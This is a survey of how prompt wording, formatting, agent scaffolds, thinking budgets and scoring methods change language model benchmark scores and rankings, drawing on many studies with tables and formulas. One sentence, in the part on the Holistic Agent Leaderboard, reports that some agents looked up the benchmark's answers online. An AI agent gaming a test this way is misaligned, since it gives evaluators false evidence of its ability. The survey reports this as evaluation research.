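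Liang and colleagues argue that a suite meant to compare models has to use the same prompting method for every model, since otherwise it compares combinations of models and prompts. They chose short, plain prompts to encourage developers to build models that respond well to ordinary language. They concede that some models may do better with other prompts.

Mai and Liang give an example of comparing models without a common method. Google announced that Gemini Ultra had scored 90.04% on MMLU, using an elaborate form of step-by-step reasoning, and compared this with GPT-4's score from a standard prompt with five examples. With the standard prompt, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, below the 86.4% that OpenAI reported for GPT-4.

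Mai and Liang also ran 25 models on MMLU and compared the results with the scores the developers had reported. All eight models available only through a company's interface scored lower than reported, by an average of 3.1 points. The 17 models with downloadable weights scored an average of half a point higher than reported. One possible explanation is that developers of commercial models put more work into their prompts, but the comparison does not prove this, because some companies tested internal versions that outsiders cannot run and the prompts for Claude were not quite standard. Anthropic's interface rejected any prompt for Claude 2 that did not follow its conversation format, and Claude 3 replied in full sentences until Mai and Liang added "Answer with only a single letter."

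The argument for letting each model use its best set-up is that a common prompt can badly underrate some models. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-NeoX 20B on ARC-Easy, an easier set of science questions. It scored 72.4% in cloze format and 26.5% with lettered options, about what guessing would give. They point out that if lettered options had been customary when the model was released, researchers might have wrongly concluded that its training data were worthless.

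The prompt also changed the gaps between models' scores. On ARC-Challenge, Mistral 7B led Falcon 7B by about 10 points in cloze format and by more than 46 points with lettered options. When every model gets the same prompt, developers can also train for it. Biderman and colleagues report that some developers trained their models to match the exact format of the Open LLM Leaderboard, down to the symbols that separate parts of the prompt.

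Giving every model an identical prompt shows how they compare for someone who uses that prompt. Scores from each model's best set-up show how their upper limits compare, but only if somebody has searched equally hard for each one, and developers have much more reason to search on behalf of their own models. OLMES is a limited compromise in which Gu and colleagues run every model both in cloze format and with lettered options, and keep the better score, so the search is the same for each model. They designed the rule for models that have not yet had chat training. It slightly favours models near chance level, because they have two chances to score well by luck.

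### Shared software and records

Writing test code for each dataset takes time and introduces differences, so most laboratories start from shared software. EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness lets the user choose the benchmarks but supplies a default set-up for each. By default, it also reports a standard error with each score. Where practices conflict, its maintainers follow the procedure that model developers agree on. If there isn't one, they use the benchmark's official code, and failing that, the custom among evaluators. Biderman and colleagues explain that many developers do not let others run their models, so anyone who wants a comparison has to copy the developers' procedure. Following developers makes comparison easier, but it also gives considerable influence to companies with an interest in the result.

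HELM supplies both code and a fixed selection of benchmarks. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, is another widely used framework. OLMES is mainly a set of written decisions about how to evaluate models on ten multiple-choice datasets. Other software can adopt these decisions, and Gu and colleagues explain each one.

Even careful standards differ on how to average MMLU scores. Biderman and colleagues hold that the correct score is the average over all questions, and that weighting the 57 subjects equally instead can shift it by several points. OLMES weights the subjects equally, and Gu and colleagues say this usually makes little difference. Two teams could therefore collect identical answers, each follow a documented standard, and publish different scores.

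The last step of a run is to save the settings and, ideally, each prompt, output and score. Frameworks save these logs in incompatible formats. Batzner and colleagues introduced a common format in 2026, with programs that convert logs from lm-evaluation-harness, HELM and Inspect. Each entry records the source of the result, the version of the model, how the evaluator accessed it, the settings, and what the score means. By May 2026 their public collection covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. The collection keeps both results when two conflict, as they do for LLaMA 65B on MMLU.

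To see what item-level logs add, Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared the scores item by item. On one benchmark, the official run and the rerun followed the same procedure but used different questions, because the order of the rows in the source data had changed. On a reasoning test, the official logs for the Pythia model contained empty answers, all scored zero, while the rerun produced text and earned some points. The average scores alone would not have revealed either cause. However, logs cannot help where nobody recorded the details, and 98% of the entries in the collection do not identify the platform that ran the model.

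### Reasoning models and agents

For a model that reasons before it answers, the evaluator also has to set a thinking budget, which limits how much text the model may write while reasoning. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), ran four models at a lower and a higher setting. For Anthropic's models, "high" meant 4,096 tokens, the default in the software they used. OpenAI does not publish the budgets for its settings, so "high" may mean a very different budget for its models. In 21 of 36 comparisons, the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy. That count includes ties, and some of the benchmarks have 50 tasks or fewer, so one or two tasks can decide which setting scores higher. The results suggest that extra reasoning did not reliably help these 2025 models, but they are weaker evidence that it harmed them.

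An agent also needs a scaffold, the software that gives the model instructions and tools, carries out its actions and ends the run. Many writers call this a harness, but it is different from evaluation software such as lm-evaluation-harness. In HAL, Kapoor and colleagues tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. Earlier work had run four or more of these models with the same scaffold on only two of the nine benchmarks. HAL's 21,730 attempts at tasks, run across hundreds of virtual machines, cost about $40,000, or about $1.84 per attempt. HELM spent a similar amount on commercial models, but the whole project covered 17.4 million queries.

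The choice of scaffold affected both accuracy and cost. On Online Mind2Web, which tests how well models use websites, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. GPT-5 with SeeAct cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 with BrowserUse cost $1,577, though their accuracies differed by only two percentage points. Scaffolds built for a particular benchmark usually beat a general-purpose one. On a small set of software repair tasks, for example, they did so in 11 of 12 comparisons.

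Kapoor and colleagues also used language models to search the logs, and found problems that the scores did not show. Some agents looked up the benchmark's answers online. One scaffold for a customer service test included test items among its examples, and the team discovered this only after paying for the runs, which it then had to discard. In about 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks, the agent had run into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file.

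Later work found that newer models' scores also depend on the scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's own product, Claude Code. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran four models with each of four scaffolds on up to six benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts at 45 software repair tasks, each attempted four times.

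| Model | Codex CLI | DeepAgents | Pi CLI | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 36.1 | 31.1 | 35.6 | 32.2 |
| MiniMax M3 | 30.6 | 31.1 | 52.2 | 62.8 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 10.6 | 15.6 | 42.2 | 48.9 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 26.7 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 22.2 |

DeepSeek comes first and Kimi last with Codex CLI, but with OpenCode, Kimi is second and MiniMax's success rate is almost twice DeepSeek's. Neither scaffold is always better. On a test of planning with long documents, MiniMax scored 87.0% with Codex CLI and 21.0% with OpenCode. A run can also score poorly without any technical fault. On a test of office work lasting several simulated days, all of Kimi's attempts with Codex CLI finished normally, but its average score was 12.0 out of 100, compared with 70.4 with OpenCode.

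Some reported scaffold effects are too small to separate from chance. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved a model's score by up to four tasks out of 15, but repeating a run could move it by about two. The 32-point change for MiniMax in the table, measured over 180 attempts per scaffold, is far too large to explain by chance.

More tasks would reduce the noise but would not remove the effect of the scaffold. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* uses HAL's data to estimate how reliably a benchmark ranks models, on a scale from 0 to 1:

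reliability = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × task)/t + V(model × scaffold)/s + V(rest)/(t × s)]

Here V(model) is the variance due to lasting differences between models. V(model × task) comes from some models suiting particular tasks, V(model × scaffold) from some models suiting particular scaffolds, and V(rest) from everything else. The benchmark has t tasks and s scaffolds. Raising t shrinks every unwanted term except V(model × scaffold)/s, which only more scaffolds can reduce. Across the nine benchmarks, the estimated reliability for ranking models ranges from 0.148 to 0.841. It is lowest on Online Mind2Web, where an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise it only to 0.153. For ranking fixed pairs of model and scaffold, the range is 0.935 to 0.994. The estimates for models are rough because each benchmark has results from only two or three scaffolds.

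The argument over identical prompts also applies to agents. *Claw-Eval* (2026) runs every model in one plain scaffold with no model-specific code. It avoids products such as Claude Code because they change with each release, which makes old scores impossible to reproduce. The conditions are therefore identical, but a model that happens to suit the one scaffold keeps its full advantage. A company choosing a coding assistant can test the model and scaffold together, since it will use them together. Ranking the models themselves requires running each one in several scaffolds, which multiplies costs that are already high. Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web because they estimated that testing it there would cost about $20,000.

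## Testing each task with many prompts

Changing the wording of a prompt takes far less work than changing an agent's scaffold, so researchers have studied its effects on a large scale. For each task, they collect many templates that ask for the same thing instead of using just one, run every model on all or some of the templates, and summarise the scores.

### Building a set of prompts

Most sets start with paraphrases of the instruction. Mizrahi and colleagues generated theirs with GPT-3.5-Turbo, starting from each benchmark's original template. They used three methods:

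- asking the model to rephrase the template;
- asking it, in a single step-by-step prompt, to describe the task and then write new templates for it;
- splitting that work into three calls, which produced a description of the task, an instruction based on worked examples, and a finished template.

This gave about 5,000 paraphrases. An annotator read them all and accepted 90% of those for LMENTRY, a set of simple language tasks, and 84% of those for BIG-Bench Hard. A second annotator checked 375 of them. The two annotators' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.77 for LMENTRY and 0.49 for BIG-Bench Hard. People do not always agree, then, on whether a paraphrase keeps the meaning.

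Formatting is easier to control. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, wrote a small grammar that generates formats. It treats a prompt as a series of fields, each with a name, a separator and a place for the text. Capital letters, separators, spacing and the numbering of options can change, but the field names and their order cannot. Two equivalent formats might look like this:

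```
Passage: {text}
Answer: {text}
```

```
PASSAGE - {text} || ANSWER - {text}
```

The rules keep the meaning the same, so nobody has to check each format, but they cannot produce a new wording.

Templates written by people also need checking. For the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) filtered the PromptSource collection by hand, keeping only templates that worked with the current version of the dataset, kept the same type of task, and could be solved without inside knowledge. In one rejected template, the model had to say what the question "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" was asking for, and the expected answer was "other location", a category label that did not appear in the prompt. Every model would fail such a template, and the failure would look like prompt sensitivity.

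For some purposes, checking the paraphrases makes little difference. Mizrahi and colleagues ranked the models before and after removing the faulty paraphrases, by average score, maximum score and a combination of the two. The average Kendall's tau between the rankings was 0.95 to 0.99, excluding one task whose official scoring program appeared to contain an error. A measure based on each model's worst template needs more care, because one unsolvable template can determine the result.

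If a set varies several features at once, the number of possible prompts is the product of the number of choices for each feature, so most evaluators run only a sample. Sclar and colleagues drew ten formats at random for each task in their main experiment. They also built a search program, FormatSpread, which uses half its budget to search for the best format and half to search for the worst. It tests formats on small batches of questions and tests the promising ones on more. Searching 320 formats with GPT-3.5 cost less than $10 per task on average. PromptEval and ReliableEval also use a sample of prompts.

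### Rankings under hundreds of paraphrases

Mizrahi and colleagues ran the first large test of whether paraphrasing prompts changes how models compare. It covered 20 models and 39 tasks, with over 6.5 million answers. The main test used 16 open models with up to 15 billion parameters, and a smaller one used four OpenAI models. They ran BIG-Bench Hard on only the 11 largest open models, because it was too difficult for the rest to be compared meaningfully.

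The table shows how far the templates for a task agreed on the ranking of the models, measured by Kendall's W.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Source of templates | Lowest W | Highest W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMENTRY | 10 | Automatic paraphrases | 0.271 | 0.540 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 15 | Automatic paraphrases | 0.628 | 0.873 |
| BIG-bench Lite | 14 | 7 to 12 written by people | 0.316 | 0.913 |

Agreement was poor on every LMENTRY task and better on BIG-Bench Hard. One likely reason is that Mizrahi and colleagues added an example of the expected answer format to every BIG-Bench Hard template. The rankings still varied on BIG-bench Lite, a smaller selection of BIG-bench tasks, with templates that people wrote after the models had been trained. These templates were used to test whether the instability comes from models having seen some of the paraphrases in training.

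On 15 of the 25 tasks with automatic paraphrases, at least one pair of templates had a negative Kendall's tau, meaning that more pairs of models swapped order than kept it. On one BIG-Bench Hard task, the model T0pp came first under one wording and ninth under another. These are extreme cases. With 200 templates there are 19,900 pairs, and some would disagree by chance. The W values are better evidence of instability because they use all the templates.

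Very small edits sometimes had large effects. The examples below come from an LMENTRY task that asks for a word without a given letter.

| Edit to the template | Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "contain" to "have" | Falcon 7B | 81% | 19% |
| "excludes" to "lacks" | Flan-T5-XL | 19% | 81% |
| "excludes" to "lacks" | Flan-T5-large | 54% | 12% |
| Final full stop to colon | Nous-Hermes | 4% | 65% |
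| "word" to "term" | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 81% | 42% |

Mizrahi and colleagues picked these examples because the changes were large. The accuracies are all multiples of 1/26, presumably because there is one question per letter of the alphabet, so a difference of a few points would mean little, but the changes in the table are far larger. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" helped one Flan-T5 model and harmed another, so neither word is clearer for every model. *Brittlebench* and other studies have examined whether strict scoring rules cause part of this variation, as critics argue.

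Benchmarks' original templates often gave higher scores than the paraphrases. For the four OpenAI models, the original did better than the estimated average over paraphrases in 72.5% of cases, and for the oldest of them, davinci, it added 21 points on average. A published score from a single template may therefore be higher than the score a user would get with another wording. But the estimated maximum over all paraphrases was usually higher than the original's score.

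### Formats and combinations of changes

Sclar and colleagues varied the prompt format on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, keeping the instruction and solved examples fixed. The median gap between the best and worst of ten formats was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for LLaMA 2 13B, was 76. Larger models, more solved examples and instruction tuning did not remove the gap. Changing the format could also change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA 2 13B or 70B led the other by at least two points under one format, there was a 14% chance that it trailed by at least two points under another.

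Habba, Arviv and colleagues (2025), in *DOVE*, varied five features of multiple-choice prompts together and released more than 250 million model outputs.

| Feature | Number of choices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for the options | 6 | Capital letters, Roman numerals, Greek letters |
| Separator between options | 7 | New line, comma, "or" |
| Order of the options | 6 | Original, alphabetical, by length |
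| Wording of the instruction | 13 | With or without the name of the subject |
| Solved examples | 2 | None or five |

The product is 6,552 variants of each item. Habba and colleagues took 100 items from each of 78 datasets, which makes 7,800 items and about 51 million prompts per model. They ran five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The work took about 5,000 GPU hours and would have cost over $25,000 on a commercial cloud service.

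OLMo's accuracy on HellaSwag ranged from 1% to 99% depending on the prompt. DOVE's appendix lists seven option orders, one more than the main text, including one that always puts the correct option first and one that always puts it last. A model that always chose the first option would score 100% under the first of these orders and 0% under the second. The range may therefore come mostly from a preference for one position, and a benchmark that mixes the positions of its correct answers would show a much smaller range.

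Habba and colleagues isolated each feature by averaging accuracy over all the choices for the other four. The wording of the instruction still changed Mistral 7B's accuracy by 8 points. The best labels also differed between models. Greek letters gave one model its highest score but ranked third for Mistral.

Adding five solved examples reduced the spread of scores, but it still exceeded 20 points on all the datasets shown in the comparison. The examples made little difference on Social IQa, a test of reasoning about social situations, and on the law questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

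A model sometimes got an item wrong under every prompt in the set, whatever the wording or format. Habba and colleagues suggest treating such items as inherently hard for that model. Repeated failure is stronger evidence of difficulty than a single wrong answer, provided that someone has checked the answer key.

### Maximum, average and combined scores

Evaluators need a way to summarise the hundreds of scores for each task. Mizrahi and colleagues define four measures, all on a scale from 0 to 1, and match three of them to particular users.

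| Measure | Calculation | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Score with the model's best template | A developer building one application with a fixed instruction |
| Average | Mean score over all templates | A model developer reporting how well a new model handles different wordings |
| Saturation score | 1 − (maximum − average) | Used to calculate the combined score |
| Combined score | Saturation score × maximum | Someone choosing a model for a chatbot or a platform with many tasks |

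The saturation score measures how close a model's average comes to its best result, and is unrelated to benchmark saturation. A model that scores 0.10 with every template has a perfect saturation score of 1, although it fails most questions. The combined score multiplies the saturation score by the model's best result to prevent such a model from ranking highly.

In LMENTRY's rhyming-word task, Falcon-Instruct 7B had a maximum of 0.74 and an average of 0.17. Its saturation score is 1 − (0.74 − 0.17), or 0.43, and its combined score is 0.43 × 0.74, or about 0.32. A hypothetical model with a maximum of 0.45 and an average of 0.40 would have a saturation score of 0.95 and a combined score of about 0.43. Falcon would be the better choice for a developer who can find the best template and always use it, but the other model would be much better for a service whose users write their own prompts.

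The same choice affects comparisons between families of models. Across the LMENTRY tasks, LLaMA-based models were competitive with T5-based models by maximum score but tended to have lower average scores, because they scored close to zero on many paraphrases. For most tasks, the top three models under the original template differed from the top three by average or maximum score.

A model's combined score can fall when the model improves on one template and gets no worse on any other. The score equals M × (1 − M + A), where M is the maximum and A the average, and it starts to fall once M is greater than (1 + A)/2. If Falcon had scored 0.60 instead of 0.74 on its best template, with the average still about 0.17, its combined score would have been 0.34 instead of 0.32. Publishing the maximum and average separately avoids this problem and lets readers weigh them as they like.

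### The worst prompt

None of these measures gives the lowest result a user might get. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) argue that evaluators should report it. They had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each of a set of everyday chatbot requests, which people then checked and corrected. GPT-4 Turbo judged each model's answers against its own answers, and a model's score is its estimated percentage of wins.

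| Model | Original wording | Average | Worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 25.6 | 19.5 | 5.4 | 43.5 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 27.5 | 24.0 | 4.8 | 52.1 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 32.2 | 29.2 | 9.4 | 54.9 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 29.6 | 31.0 | 8.7 | 62.4 |

Llama 2 70B Chat scored highest with the original wording and in the worst case, while Gemma 1.1 7B scored highest on average and in the best case. Among the Llama models, the largest had a higher average than the smallest but a wider gap between its best and worst scores.

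Cao and colleagues picked the worst wording separately for each request, then averaged the results. Nobody who phrases requests consistently would hit the worst wording every time, so the 9.4 is lower than such a user should expect. Random variation in the answers and in the judge's decisions also widens the gap, because the lowest of eleven noisy scores tends to be too low.

A gap measured for each question can be much larger than a gap between templates. Suppose a dataset has two questions. One template gets only the first question right, and another gets only the second right. Both templates score 50%, so there is no gap between them, but the best and worst results for each question are 100% and 0%. Sadrieh calculated how much of the question-level gap disappears in this way:

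1 − (gap between the best and worst templates on the whole dataset) / (average gap between the best and worst templates on each question)

The result averaged 54% over 11 datasets and four models. It was above 70% on ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, and only 15% on HellaSwag, where a few templates did badly on nearly all the questions. Anyone reporting the worst case therefore has to say whether they chose the worst template per dataset or per question, and how many templates they used, since adding more can only lower the minimum and raise the maximum.

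### The risk in picking the best prompt

A model's highest score across templates is likely to overstate its accuracy with that template, even if every template is valid. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% with each of 240 templates, and an evaluator tests each template on a separate sample of 100 questions. The scores will have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the highest will be about 64% by chance. When all the templates are tested on the same questions, as they usually are, their chance errors are partly shared and the overstatement is smaller. Mizrahi and colleagues advise choosing the template on one set of questions and measuring its score on another.

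Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, tested how often the best prompt changes with the sample of questions. They wrote 20 prompts each for GSM8K and MMLU, and ran three small models on five random samples each of 50, 100 and 200 questions. The best prompt could change even when the rankings were similar. For Phi-3-mini on GSM8K with 200 questions, the average Spearman correlation between samples was 0.91, but only two of the ten pairs of samples had the same best prompt. For Mistral 7B on MMLU, each of the five samples of 200 questions had a different best prompt.

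Picking the wrong prompt may matter little in practice, because most of the instability came from prompts with similar averages. Du and colleagues propose ranking prompts by a cautious estimate, the mean score minus the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of samples. This favors prompts with steady scores. In nine comparisons on GSM8K, the method picked a better prompt than the plain mean three times, an equally good one four times and a worse one twice. This is weak evidence for the method, because each comparison used only five samples.

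Pooling answers from many prompts can also help with choosing a prompt. Using DOVE's data, Habba and colleagues compared ways to choose one after seeing only some of the results. Picking the prompt with the highest observed score became reliable only after tens of millions of answers. Choosing each feature of the prompt separately worked better, for example by taking the labels with the highest average accuracy across all the prompts that used them. Each average draws on many more answers than a single prompt's score.

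A search can also find prompts that raise a model's score but are irrelevant to the task, as *Spurious Prompts* (2026) describes. The prompts it found for OLMo 3 7B generally did not work for other models or benchmarks, although some partly transferred between two mathematics tests. A developer who reports only the highest score across prompts could be reporting this kind of effect.

### Whether good prompts work for other models

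Sclar and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the scores that different models got from the same formats, and later studies of wording found similar results. A suite builder therefore can't assume that the best template for one model is also the best for others.

Cao and colleagues used Kendall's W to measure how closely different models agreed when ranking the eleven wordings of each request. It was 0.548 for two Gemma models, 0.443 for three Llama models and 0.238 for all seven models. They interpret the higher values as moderate agreement within a family, but W is higher by chance when fewer rankings are compared. The average Spearman correlation between pairs of models, which is (kW − 1)/(k − 1) for k models, is about 0.10 for the Gemma models, 0.16 for the Llama models and 0.11 for all seven, so agreement was slight in every group. Part of the disagreement may be noise,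 since each ranking depends on the answers to a single request.

Rankings are steadier over whole datasets, but the best template still often differs between models. Sadrieh reports that the best template was the same across models on only about 30% of datasets, and the worst on about 43%, so bad templates seem to carry over between models somewhat more often than good ones. Two models choosing at random from six templates would agree about 17% of the time.

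Prompts produced by automatic optimisation, in which a program repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps versions that score well, give mixed results:

- *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) optimised prompts for DeepSeek-V3 on five BIG-Bench Hard tasks and tried them on Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1. They usually beat the original prompts, but the gains were generally smaller than on DeepSeek-V3, and a few scores fell.
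- *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested every pairing of 11 models on 400 ANLI questions. Using a prompt optimised for another model lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on average, compared with the model's own starting prompt. About 90% of the individual answers stayed the same.
- Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, optimised prompts for eight models on chess puzzles. One model's prompt improved the results of all seven others, while another's made five of them worse.

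These results can be consistent with each other if an optimised prompt contains both a clearer description of the task, which could help any model, and corrections for one model's frequent mistakes, which would be useless or harmful to a model that does not make them. None of the three experiments separates these effects, but they do show that tuning a shared template on one model risks giving that model an advantage. Using a varied set of templates for all the models, or searching equally hard for a good prompt for each model, reduces the risk.

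Prompts that nobody has tuned for a particular model can have a much smaller effect. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public administration, tested 15 models with three prompts, from generic to specific. On one measure of how closely an answer matches a reference text, the specific prompt raised the average score by 0.028, while the best and worst models were 0.121 apart. The strongest and weakest groups stayed separate under all three prompts, but some models in the middle moved by up to ten places, because a change of 0.01 or 0.02 was enough to pass several others. A few prompts may therefore be enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but not to rank the ones in between.

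### Training models on many wordings

Developers can also try to make the model itself less sensitive to the prompt. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, compared several training methods on four Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. They took their design from the T0 study, training the models on 48 datasets and testing them on 11 with task types absent from training.

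Training with several templates per dataset generally worked better than training with one. The small models gained most from a schedule in which each batch of training examples used only one template. Scores measured overlap with the correct answer on a scale of 0 to 1. The schedule raised the score on the worst template from 0.210 to 0.363 for Llama 3.2 1B and from 0.308 to 0.449 for Qwen3 0.6B. For Llama 3.1 8B, however, several multi-template methods lowered that score. The gap between the best and worst templates remained between 40% and 57% of performance under every method.

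When a batch contained every template for the same example, at least one template would have increased the value of a parameter while another would have decreased it, for 57% to 64% of the model's parameters. Putting the templates in different batches avoids combining these conflicting changes in one update. The best schedule is still uncertain. In his thesis, which used a somewhat different set of training templates, Sadrieh got the highest average accuracy on three of the four models by mixing templates and examples at random.

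Sadrieh and Štefánik also tested two methods that explicitly reward consistency. PPCL penalises a model for giving different output probabilities when the same example is worded differently, and CoIN trains it to form similar internal representations of those wordings. Neither reliably beat the simpler schedules. For the Llama models, PPCL produced the most consistent probabilities on new examples of the training tasks, but this advantage disappeared on the unfamiliar tasks. Developers therefore still have to test a model with several prompts on a new task, even if it handles different wordings well on familiar ones.

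## Does prompt sensitivity lie in the model or in the scoring?

A model's score can change with the prompt because the model gives a different answer, or because it gives the same answer in a form that the scoring rule marks incorrectly. Suppose the right answer is option B, 76. With one template the model writes "B", and with another it writes "There are 76". A program that checks for a letter marks the second reply wrong, although a person would accept both. Evaluators can fix these scoring errors with a better rule, but real changes in the model's answers will also affect the people who use it.

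### Replacing strict rules with an LLM judge

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from scoring that misreads the models' answers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. Four of the models were open, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and three were commercial: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The templates changed the instruction, the labels on the options or the requested form of reply, but not the question itself.

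Most of the benchmarks were scored both by an older method and by an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which compared each reply with the reference answer. The older methods were answer probabilities for three multiple-choice tests, word overlap for NarrativeQA (questions about stories), and, for MATH, a program that compares mathematical expressions.

On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across the templates was 0.28 when scored with answer probabilities and 0.005 when scored with the judge. With probabilities, its accuracy ranged from 25%, which is chance level, to 90%. The wording of some templates may be one reason. In one, the model is supposed to reply "I have chosen option [choice]", so the next word should be "I", and the probabilities of the answers at that point are a poor guide to the model's choice.

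The rankings also became steadier. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between the rankings that different templates produced.

| Benchmark | Older scoring | LLM judge, same models | LLM judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 (0.40 in the paper's text) | 0.87 | – |
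| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | – | – | 0.81 |

The middle column is the fair comparison for the three multiple-choice tests, because the older scoring covered only the four open models there. Adding the commercial models raises the correlation partly because they are easy to tell apart from the open models. On ARC-Challenge, all three commercial models scored above all four open ones. With four models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, and swapping both the top two and the bottom two lowers it to 0.6. The correlation on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, is only 0.50, so the ranking there was still considerably unstable with the judge.

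The improvement does not depend on using newer models. Hua and colleagues also ran the ARC-style comparison on two older models. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the standard deviation fell from 0.141 to 0.018 when the judge did the scoring, and average accuracy rose from 37% to 56%.

On the multiple-choice tests, the experiment changed two things at once, scoring written answers instead of probabilities and using a judge instead of a fixed rule, so it does not show that a judge is necessary. On MATH, where the program could recognise equivalent expressions, the older scoring was as steady as the judge. Careful extraction of answers can work for other tests too. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports that its first author checked 1,280 replies, mostly ones that the scoring pipeline had marked wrong or unreadable, and found only 17 scoring errors.

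Scoring by answer probability favours familiar wording, so it can also exaggerate the gap between two models. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained one model on English text and another on a Spanish translation of the same text. On ARC-Easy, the English model led by 71.6% to 66.3% when answers were scored by probability. When the models had to write the answer, they scored 33.1% and 33.2%. Scoring each option by the most probable of up to six wordings brought the gap below one point. Some of the gap could be real, since translation loses information, but most of it disappeared without any change to the models.

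### What people found when they marked the answers

For each benchmark, Hua and colleagues also had three students mark one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the mark was the same under every template. This share ranged from 52% on GPQA Diamond to 88% on SimpleQA.

They take this as evidence that templates have little effect on correctness. But the mark still changed at least once on 27% of the questions, and on nearly half of those in GPQA. People did the marking, so a rigid scoring program cannot have caused these changes. The other 73% includes questions that the model got wrong every time. The human check supports the claim that strict scoring exaggerates prompt sensitivity, but counts against the stronger claim that the sensitivity is only an artefact of scoring.

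### The judges' own errors

The students' majority verdicts agreed closely with the LLM judge (0.92, corrected for chance). Agreement was lower on NarrativeQA (0.67), but the students agreed with one another only slightly more there (0.69), so the answers may be hard to judge.

Changing the judge to GPT-4o-mini made almost no difference to the ARC-Challenge results, except for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The standard deviation of its accuracy across templates was 0.020 when it judged its own answers and 0.005 when GPT-4o-mini judged them. A judge can therefore add some apparent prompt sensitivity.

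In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) measured scoring errors for 36 models on 15 tasks. They told every model to end with "Final answer:" and the answer, then compared several scoring methods with labels from a large language model that agreed with human markers 97.5% of the time. Pattern matching lowered Qwen3 32B's score on multiple-choice tests by 23.8 points and its rank by about 18 places. Gemma 3 4B lost no points and rose about six places. Nearly all of Qwen's loss came from answers that the program found but failed to match with the reference.

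The table shows how often three methods agreed with the reference labels.

| Task | Pattern matching | Qwen3 0.6B as judge | Qwen3 14B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 88.1% | 50.2% | 98.6% |
| GPQA | 68.0% | 65.9% | 95.3% |
| SQuAD-v2 (answers from a passage) | 72.3% | 62.7% | 81.1% |

The larger judge beat pattern matching on all three tasks but still misjudged almost a fifth of the SQuAD answers. The small judge did worse than pattern matching. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues propose an alternative that needs less compute, a 210-million-parameter classifier trained only to check answers. It agreed with the labels on 98.5% of MMLU answers and 89.3% of SQuAD answers.

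The wording of a judge's prompt can matter too. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two equivalent instructions for picking the better of two responses, using ten questions. The majority choice stayed the same on eight questions for GPT-4o-mini and seven for GPT-4.1-mini. Ten questions is a very small sample, and choosing between two responses is harder than comparing an answer with a reference. Still, a suite that uses a judge needs to fix and publish the judge's prompt, as it would any other template.

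### Splitting the variance between items and prompts

*Brittlebench* reaches a more pessimistic conclusion than Hua and colleagues. It tests GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models from the Llama and Qwen families. Many of its prompt changes alter the question itself, whereas Hua and colleagues changed only the text around it. An LLM judge found that the changes most likely to alter the meaning had removed crucial information in only five of 2,400 cases.

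The table shows how many percentage points each model lost under the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. The prompts contained no solved examples.

| Kind of change | Examples | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Six open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level | Typos, missing small words, extra spaces, split words | 6.49 | 9.32 | 7.1 to 9.4 |
| Padding | Five quotation marks, spaces or new lines at each end | 1.87 | 0.77 | 5.4 to 21.6 |
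| Added text | A persona, an emotional appeal, an explanatory paraphrase | 1.56 | 4.75 | 0.8 to 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | New vocabulary, new sentence structure, free rewriting | 0.38 | 5.66 | 0.0 to 1.2 |
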